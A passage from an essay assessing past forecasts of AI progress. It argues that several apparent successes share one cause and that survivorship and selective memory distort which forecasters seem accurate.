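Todd's evidence is good for the period and skills he covers, but most of his measures depend on the same development. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards worked better than expected, which raised scores in maths and programming, lengthened METR's time horizons and made coding agents worth paying for. Someone who underestimated this method would have predicted slower progress than occurred on nearly every measure in the table, so the five results are much weaker evidence than five independent errors would be. Todd also reports that caution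 was right about the economy, since most forecasters, including him, expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Over a longer period, the forecasts erred in both directions. The 2016 respondents' forecasts were roughly right until about 2022, but after that AI improved at reasoning and writing sooner than they expected. Robots have improved more slowly than they expected, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists was also too early. Cotra's forecast and the surveys' dates for human-level AI cannot yet be judged. Todd's results are a good reason to move forecasts earlier for work that a computer can check, but a much weaker one for nursing or house repairs.

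### Whose forecasts people remember

People who forecast human-level AI early and backed the right method now run AI companies or appear on podcasts, which makes their record look better than that of the group they came from. Suppose that in 2010 a hundred researchers each committed their careers to one of ten methods chosen at random. Whichever method succeeded, about ten of them would look far-sighted, and journalists would interview those ten.

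With so many forecasts on record, one that names the correct date may be right by chance. By 2018 AI Impacts had counted about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. If these were spread evenly over a century, about 65 of them would fall within two years of any given year. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, Legg's forecast will look remarkable, but somebody was almost certain to have named that year. Good's forecast for the twentieth century, Yudkowsky's guess of 2008 or 2010 and Goertzel's forecast of ten years came from equally committed believers, but far fewer people quote those forecasts.

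Selective memory also makes forecasters look less accurate than they were. Hinton's remark about radiologists is famous because it failed, while few people remember the modest forecasts about poker or translation that were roughly right.

Complete records help to correct for this. The emails from the OpenAI lawsuit, for example, include Sutskever's wrong guesses from 2017 about simulated worlds and faster hardware, along with his correct one about large experiments. A reader who knew only about his later success would overestimate how accurate his forecast was. Legg deserves more credit than someone who named a lucky year, because he published his reasoning and a range of dates in advance and kept to them.

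Choosing the group before the outcome is known works better still. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire makes this possible because it recorded, in 2012 and 2013, which methods people favoured and when they expected human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the two, so even the respondents who picked the winning method had no distinctive view of when human-level AI would arrive.
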